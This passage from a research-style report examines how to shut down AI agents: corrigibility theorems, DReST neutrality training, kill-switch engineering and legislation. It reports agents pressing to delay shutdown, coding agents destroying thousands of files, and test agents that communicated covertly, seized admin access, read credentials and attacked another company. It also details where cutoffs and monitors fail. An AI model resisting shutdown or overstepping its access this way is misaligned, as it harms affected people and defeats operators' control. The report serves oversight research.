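A developer who wants to be sure that an agent will not manipulate the button must therefore break at least one condition. One seemingly obvious way is to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this dislike was strong and general enough, because "manipulating the button" is a complicated concept and nobody can reliably predict what a trained system will do.

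Another proposal adjusts the agent's goal so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much to it as continuing. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent would act as if shutdown were impossible, so it would have no reason to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad doesn't dispute Thornley's proof, but thinks it leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but once told to drop it, would rather drop it. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

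Thorstad gives two reasons why a request to shut down could change the agent's choice. The request is evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic, so the agent may now expect a better outcome from shutting down. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between obeying a request and defying it, so it doesn't meet Thornley's condition of having no objection to manipulating the button. Thorstad adds that developers would need to train the agent specifically to dislike manipulation only if it were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which Thornley's theorem doesn't show.

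These are fair criticisms of predicting disaster directly from the theorem. But the argument that a request is evidence repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it fails in the same way when the agent is confident that the human is wrong. In Thorstad's version, the request also arrives before the agent decides what to do about the button. An agent could disable the button weeks earlier, when nobody had a reason to request shutdown. His definition of the problem rules out preventing shutdown requests, so he needs an answer for this case too.

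He also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). It concerns a trained agent that, in an unfamiliar situation, can shut down or move to a state it can keep revisiting. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the better choice, swapping the rewards of the two states reverses this, because the agent can then collect the higher reward repeatedly (as long as it doesn't discount the future too steeply). If the agent is equally likely to have learned the original or the swapped rewards, the chance that it prefers shutdown is at most one half. With nine such states to choose from, the chance is at most one in ten.

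Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two sets are equally likely. That assumption implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met, whereas a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This objection is convincing, but it doesn't show that models will generalise towards accepting shutdown. In the tests described earlier, they did so only some of the time.

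### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The fact-finding agent would always choose 5 facts over 4 in trajectories of the same length, but would choose at random between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 5.

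It might seem that such an agent would also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues answer that an agent in the real world rarely gets to pick the length of its run, and can only change the odds. Thornley has proved that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences is neutral, meaning that it never pays a cost to shift probability between different lengths. A test prompt about drafting a mayor's speech illustrates this:

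| Choice | Short run | Long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score spends the time to get a longer run, but a neutral agent doesn't, because doing so would make its speech worse however long the run lasted.

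To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues devised a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same game many times in a row, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value c, it receives:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current game, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length. Dividing by m, the most coins the agent could collect in a game of that length, stops longer games from earning a higher reward because they offer more coins. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats a length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has just played two long games gets 0.9 times the normal reward for a third and 1.11 times for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so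 it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, and its best strategy is to choose at random.

Thornley and colleagues measured how neutral and how useful the agent was. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. They proved that any policy that maximises the DReST reward also maximises both measures, and found that simple agents learned to be useful and neutral in small gridworlds.

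In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether this carries over to situations the agents haven't seen. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. In the revised version, they also fine-tuned two language models on multiple-choice questions about shorter and longer runs, and tested them on new kinds of task.

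| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79% of the time would have a neutrality of 0.75, so the gridworld agents were far from an even split. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that these agents were more useful than agents with the ordinary reward, and suspect that random choices kept them from memorising the training gridworlds. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the gridworlds they had trained on.

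The more important test used 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech, where the models could pay to delay shutdown. DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the more likely choice fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen, and from 53% to zero for Llama. This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent would never pay, and software that samples from Qwen's probabilities would still pay to delay shutdown about three times in ten.

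### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness doesn't reflect a loss in performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4 in a longer game. An ordinary agent always gets 4, while a neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 3, yet both score 1 for usefulness. If the second coin were worth 400, the averages would be 400 and 201. The absolute loss can grow without limit, but with two lengths chosen equally often it can't exceed half of what the ordinary agent gets.

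Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he'll be better off with the money. The tax evader ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time to do good work. Thorstad considers this a serious drawback in a measure meant to prevent a danger that the theorems don't establish.

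Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "useful". They argue that, outside such simple games, a neutral agent would behave roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die. It would plan sensibly for both a short run and a long one, but wouldn't give up anything to change the odds of either. They haven't yet tested how much useful work such an agent would do.

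If they are right, the typical loss in usefulness would be closer to the drop from 6.5 to 6.0 in the speech example than to an agent choosing at random whether to finish a job. Some loss seems unavoidable, because the training is meant to stop the agent from spending effort to keep running, even when more time would help the user. An operator could reduce the loss by extending the run herself when a job needs it.

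### From an ideal agent to a trained one

A theorem about an ideal agent applies to a trained agent only if training has produced one that meets the theorem's conditions. The language models scored almost perfectly on the test of preferences between runs of different lengths. In theory, an agent that has such preferences and meets some further conditions never gives anything up to delay shutdown. Yet the models gave that choice a probability of 0.23 to 0.30. The experiment doesn't show whether their preferences were different on the new prompts or they didn't meet the further conditions.

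The proof about DReST has a similar limit. It covers only policies that earn the highest possible reward. The gridworld agents' neutrality was about 0.75 on new gridworlds, so they hadn't learned a policy that earns the highest reward in every gridworld.

To apply a theorem to a trained agent, researchers would have to test whether the theorem's conditions hold in the kind of work the agent will do. For the off-switch game, they could vary how often the overseer errs and how much is at stake, and see whether the agent defers when it should according to the formula. They would also need to check how often the agent is right when it claims to be 95% sure.

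To test Thornley's proposal, researchers could improve the short option slightly and see whether the agent still chooses at random. An agent that merely values the two options equally would switch to the better one every time. The test should also give the agent real ways to affect its shutdown. So far, the language models have only picked a lettered answer, and the researchers have read off the probability of each letter. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that browse the web and operate computers.

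They also intend to test whether neutrality is easier to train reliably than good goals in general. Thornley expects it to be, because neutrality is fairly simple and a developer can easily observe how long an agent chose to run. The proposal depends heavily on this, since it is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown when its other goals have turned out wrong. If neutrality fails in the same unfamiliar situations as those goals, it will be missing when someone needs to stop the agent.

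## Stopping an agent from outside

Training may fail to produce an agent that accepts shutdown, so an operator also needs ways to stop the agent without its help. Engineers have built such mechanisms into machinery for decades, and much of their work applies to AI agents, especially when everything an agent has started runs on equipment the operator controls.

### Lessons from safety engineering

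In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of nuclear power reactor, electromagnets need continuous power to hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

A reactor core still needs cooling after shutdown, because radioactive decay initially produces about 6% as much heat as the reactor does at full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three cores melted. A reactor's safe state therefore requires cooling as well as shutdown, so some equipment has to keep working.

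Factory machines have emergency stops, which the international standard ISO 13850 covers. A related standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Category 1 can be safer for a machine such as one with a heavy spinning blade, which may stop sooner if the motor brakes it than if it coasts. The standard also requires an emergency stop to override all the machine's other functions. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart it.

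For an AI agent, a category 0 stop would end all its processes at once. A category 1 stop would first complete or cancel any payment in progress, then withdraw the agent's access. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should handle the payment within a fixed deadline, because an agent that resists shutdown could misuse the extra time. Pausing an agent while its passwords still work resembles a category 2 stop, which is convenient for routine checks but isn't an emergency stop.

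A watchdog timer deals with software that has frozen. It counts down, usually on separate hardware, and restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state unless the main program resets the count in time. But a misbehaving agent usually hasn't frozen and would still reset the timer, so an agent's watchdog should depend on a signal from something outside the agent.

The simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better and normally runs the system, but nobody can fully verify it. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. If the module checks once a second, it has to switch whenever the complex controller could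 take the system into such a state within the next second.

A similar idea has a good record in fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually calculates an automatic recovery path and compares it with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and hands back control. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s credited it with saving about ten pilots, including one who had passed out in a dive. That count relies on investigators' judgements about individual flights, but the unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

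The system's designers ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering. So it waits until almost the last moment, which engineers can calculate from the aircraft's speed, position and handling. Nobody can do that calculation for an agent with access to a company's email. But the simple controller for an email agent can be very simple, because doing nothing is usually safe.

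### Where to cut

An operator can cut an agent off at several layers. None of these cutoffs reverses anything the agent has already done.

| Cutoff | What it stops | What it misses | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | The agent's software on one machine | Background programs, other copies, automatic restarts | The operating system, and a complete list of the agent's processes |
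| Revoke credentials | New access to accounts and services | Damage to local files, sessions already open, other credentials the agent holds | The access checks of every service |
| Cut the network | Communication with other machines, including a remote model | Local programs, work that other services have accepted | The firewall, and the absence of any other connection |
| Cut the computing power | Everything running on that machine | Copies elsewhere, work that other services have accepted | Whoever controls the power supply or cloud account |

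Ending the process was enough for Summer Yue, whose agent ran on one machine. In a data centre, the software that manages programs often restarts any that stop unexpectedly, so the operator has to disable the restart as well.

Revoking credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give an agent access) also affects copies of the agent that use the same ones, even if the operator doesn't know where those copies are running. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because many services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether someone has revoked it.

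Cutting the network has the most effect when an agent's harness and model run on different machines. Without the link, the harness can't get new decisions from the model, although a program the agent has already launched may keep running. Operators who manage the agent's machine over the same network may lock themselves out, so they need a separate connection.

Cutting the power works even if the operating system no longer responds. But it can corrupt half-written data, and it erases the machine's memory, which investigators may need. If there is time, it seems better to disconnect the network and revoke the credentials first, then freeze the processes and save a copy of the memory.

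Stopping an agent is harder when other companies' systems are involved. According to Gulf News, a business whose agent has already sent a payment instruction has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Gulf News adds that a provider's control over its own service doesn't cover copies of a model that other people run independently. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks AI agents, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet globally.

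An agent must not have access to its stop switch at any layer. An agent with administrator rights on a machine can often disable the software meant to stop it, even if that software worked perfectly in tests.

### Permissions that lapse

A revocation has to reach every service the agent uses, and it may not get there if the operator's own systems have failed. The alternative, as with the reactor's magnets, is to let the agent's access lapse unless its permission is continually renewed. Suppose a payment agent's credential expires after 60 seconds, and a separate controller renews it every 20 seconds unless someone has sent a stop command. If the controller crashes, loses its connection or is disabled by an attack, the renewals stop and the agent loses access within a minute.

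An agent may still be carrying out an action when its credential expires. If the credential lasts one minute and the agent's longest action takes five, the last effect could come almost six minutes after the last renewal, unless each service checks the credential again before the action takes effect.

Short permissions also cause accidental stops. In this example, the agent loses access if two renewals in a row go missing. If each renewal has an independent 1% chance of failing, that happens about three times a week. Extending the credential to 70 seconds lets the agent survive two missed renewals, and accidental stops fall to fewer than two a year. (Real network failures tend to come in clusters, so the improvement would probably be smaller.)

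In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends a version of this, in which agents get credentials with a time limit so that they "don't operate in perpetuity". Cloud services already offer such credentials, though they commonly last minutes or hours. A short expiry works well if the controller is lost, but it doesn't stop an agent whose misbehaviour nobody has noticed, because the controller will keep renewing its access.

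### Agents faster than people

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted tens of thousands of his working files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent deleted an old copy. In that copy, 614 folders were links to other places on the computer, including the live files, and the deletion followed them. The account comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted, so the details are uncertain.

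TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the cleanup removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them from the live project. The average was 468 live files a second. At that rate, someone who took 30 seconds to notice the problem and stop it would have lost about 14,000 live files. A credential that expired after 60 seconds would have allowed about 28,000 deletions, assuming it had applied to local files at all.

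The agent had also written a script to do the deleting. The script's safeguard for linked folders protected only the top level. Once the script was running, it needed no further decisions from the model, so a stop command that took effect between model steps would have come too late. A harness that counted the agent's actions might have counted the whole script as one action. To limit the damage, the computer itself would have had to block the deletions, for example by giving the agent read-only access to the live files.

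Other agents have been faster. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's data while trying to fix a problem in a routine task. In another case, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, stopped the process by hand but was too late to save his files.

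Guillemot got most of his data back from other records. The developer with 48,000 missing files couldn't, because the deletion had also destroyed the project's local version history and he had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. When damage happens this fast, a backup that the agent can't change or delete is more useful than a stop button.

### How OpenAI's agents came to a stop

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity test took days, so people had more chances to step in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

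| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
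| 5 July | Staff investigated the failure of an internal service and found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It removed the intruder's access and published a disclosure |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert | Staff began stopping the test runs |
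| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face's disclosure | It blocked new runs of the test and cut network access |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's system used language models to sort important security signals from routine activity, and that combining those signals revealed the intrusion. Detection still took days, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

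OpenAI didn't knowingly stop the attack. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's staff started stopping runs. METR doesn't know why the runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face then closed off the remaining access on its own systems.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow for an agent that acts in seconds. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read stored credentials, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. Besides stopping the runs, security staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

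Finding every copy took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI also moved the models' weights into restricted storage so that nobody could simply start them again.

By 7 July, OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but the people in charge hadn't understood what the agents had been doing. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

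The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident on 28 July and dealt with it faster. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already acted before the discovery.

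OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its monitors now page staff day and night about the most severe alerts, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and to end tests automatically if paged staff don't respond. Its long-term goal, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

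OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since no such monitor was running on the test. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight while investigating the incident, so the claim may be too favourable. The 30-minute rule could have made a large difference to an attack that lasted days, but none to a deletion that took 103 seconds.

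### Official advice and stand-down drills

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will replace. The NCSC advises organisations to first ask how much autonomy an agent needs and what could go wrong, then restrict its access and run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment). According to DIGIT, they should also write down any limits the agent must not cross and tell it when to stop and ask for approval.

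The NCSC doesn't rely on the agent following those instructions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. Gulf News adds that the NCSC thinks ending the agent's processes may not be enough, and that an emergency control may also have to restrict network access and disconnect the agent from the machines running its model. This is sensible advice for an agent whose parts run in several places, but each organisation still has to find out where they run.

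Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations test their agents with "stand-down drills", telling them to stop and then checking that they have lost access to the organisation's systems and are no longer doing anything. The article argues that agents should get no access until they pass, and that organisations should test them as a team. The July incident supports testing them as a team, because agents that met other agents did things that tests of single agents might never have revealed.

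A good drill would test what a cutoff tends to miss. The organisers could queue a harmless payment, have the agent start a background program and a sub-agent, and then send the stop command. They should record when the last effect occurs anywhere, including on other companies' systems, rather than when the agent's screen stops updating. They should also repeat the drill with the controller disconnected, to check whether permissions lapse.

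Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, which is a serious problem for drills that measure whether an agent obeys. It matters less for drills of an external cutoff, which shouldn't need the agent's cooperation. Even then, an agent might leave the cutoff alone only because it suspects a test.

### Commercial kill switches

Security companies have started selling kill switches while legislators debate whether to require them. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, has added one to its software for monitoring agents. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that the switch can stop an agent where it is running, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network. This covers several of the layers described above, including automatic restarts, but Cybernews cites no independent tests.

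Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga presumably has a commercial interest in detection, but OpenAI's experience mostly supports his view. OpenAI had an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June and didn't stop the test. Once its staff decided to act in July, they could begin stopping runs the same day.

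Parnes's argument is weaker on completing a shutdown. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running version of the models, and it had no tool that could halt every relevant run at once. Detection also can't help much if the damage takes nine seconds, because nobody would have time to respond even to a perfect alarm.

Other products place controls in the path of the agent's requests. Sherlock recommends sending all requests through a gateway, which can check for sudden bursts of activity, unusually large data transfers or repeated permission denials. In September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level product to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. Even an agent that controls the operating system may be unable to change the hardware.

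### What stopping costs

Turning an agent off is safe only if its work can stop at any point. An agent stopped while converting a database may leave it half in the old format and half in the new. A trading agent may have bought one asset but not yet sold the one meant to balance it, and an agent that controls a building's heating can't leave the heating off in winter. For each job, someone has to decide in advance what the safe state is and write ordinary software that can put the system in that state without the model. For example, the software could restore the last complete version of the database or switch the heating to a plain thermostat.

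A false alarm also has a cost, which depends on what the alarm triggers. Suppose that stopping a misbehaving agent in time prevents £5,000 of damage, that pausing a well-behaved one costs £10, and that shutting it down completely costs £500. If p is the chance that the alarm is correct, acting on it is worthwhile when:

p × 5,000 > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong stop

A pause is then worthwhile if at least 0.2% of alarms are correct, and a full shutdown only if about 9% are. In the earlier example of a monitor for rare resistance, 0.9% of alarms were correct. That would justify an automatic pause, provided the pause prevents the damage, but not an automatic shutdown. The numbers are invented, but they show why it is useful to make pauses less disruptive.

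IT Brew points out that shutting down a model could interrupt critical services that rely on it, and asks whether the software's vendor or the customer's head of IT should make the decision. According to CyberMaterial, earlier NCSC guidance tells organisations to decide before deployment who has the authority to shut an agent down. Otherwise, the person who notices the problem may spend the first half-hour looking for someone allowed to act.

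A kill switch that can stop every agent in a company needs at least as much care as the agents, because anyone who gains control of it can halt the business without breaking into anything else. A mistake by its legitimate owner can do the same. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

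Agents could also misuse a stop command. METR found that the agents in the July incident had developed their own conventions for coordinating, including messages such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". If a harness accepted stop commands from any sender, one agent could halt another that was supposed to be checking its work. The harness should verify who sent a command, using a method that still works when the usual login system is down.

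Factories make it easier to stop a machine than to restart it. Anybody nearby can press the emergency button, but starting the machine again takes a deliberate reset and a separate command. The same rule would suit most agents. Any member of staff could pause one, but only a few people could let it resume, after checking its unfinished work. For an agent that runs something like a hospital's systems, even a pause might need a second person's agreement, which would make stopping it slower.

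## What laws and standards require

Few laws require companies to build cutoffs for AI systems, and fewer let officials order their use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Duties to document, disclose and report are more common, but they rarely include explaining why a system took a particular action. Politicians in Washington and California want to go further on stopping, but their plans were still proposals at the start of December 2026.

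### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on explaining and stopping AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring or credit scoring and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products. An assistant that sorts someone's private email, like Summer Yue's, would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (the company that puts a system on the market) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. Someone refused a loan, for example, can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That may help the applicant contest the refusal, but it comes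 too late to prevent it. Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its output, so a plausible but wrong feature attribution might well pass.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The drafters evidently recognised that switching a system off isn't always safe, but as Perez points out, the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify how to reach one. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, a system should have built-in constraints it can't override. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, but only as one way a provider may make a system robust.

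None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk category, so it will presumably have little effect before then either.

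### Who can order a stop

Under the EU AI Act, whoever the deployer assigns to oversee a system controls its stop button. The deployer must suspend use of a system it has reason to think is dangerous, and the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall one that breaks the rules. No public authority can operate the stop button itself, but national authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system already in use, after first giving the company a deadline of up to 15 working days.

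The European Commission can separately require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind inside most agents. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez objects that the Act requires all these parties to notify one another but doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

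South Korea and Vietnam give officials more direct power over a running system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete national scheme in his survey. He doubts that South Korea's scheme would work in an emergency, because many agencies share the power and none was set up specifically to use it.

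American officials have no such power under any AI law, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass that had worried the government.

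### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that Congress should set up a procedure in advance because in the June episode Washington had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". To create one, he wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

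The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

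The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

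Two of the bill's definitions may be hard to apply. A covered incident has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the July attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being a structured test once the agents reached another company's systems, but the bill doesn't settle this. The released draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack. A system concealing an "intention" from a monitor can also count as an incident. The bill doesn't require developers to make intentions readable, and chain-of-thought monitors and probes often miss things, so officials would probably have to rely on what the system did.

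### California's proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that brought forward two new laws on independent AI auditing and set up an expert panel. The order didn't require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). It gave officials and experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. They were to consider a switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

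Newsom released the panel's recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger has passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect immediately.

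California's officials could therefore act before a disaster, whereas the federal bill allows action only after an incident. California's approach seems better for an emergency stop, although acting earlier means relying on weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms.

The recommendations are not binding. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 26 November) reports that Newsom has since drafted legislation and wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December.

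### Voluntary standards and pledges

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the American standards agency NIST, calls for organisations to explain and document their models. It also calls for mechanisms, with people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't behave as intended. The framework is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

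ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and companies can get certified against it. According to Perez, its guidance mentions plans for rolling a system back, ways to turn features off, and telling users how and when to override the system. None of this requires that the system be stoppable, so a certificate is poor evidence that a company can halt its agents.

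In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set limits on severe risks, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits, and to be open about their approach. The commitments cover decisions about whether to build or release a model, but not how to stop one that is already running. Perez found the same gap in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

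| Rule | Status at the start of December 2026 | Explanation | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Output that deployers can interpret, and explanations for people affected by decisions | A stop procedure that leads to a safe state |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the House | No duty to explain | Ability to shut down, and government orders after an incident |
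| California recommendations | Not binding, legislation drafted | Independent audits and wider incident reporting | Demonstrated ability to shut down, and state orders in an emergency |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Explained and documented models | Mechanisms to disengage or deactivate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Information for users | Guidance on rollback and override |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Openness about how the company handles risk | No development or deployment beyond a risk limit |

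### What stopped harmful AI in practice

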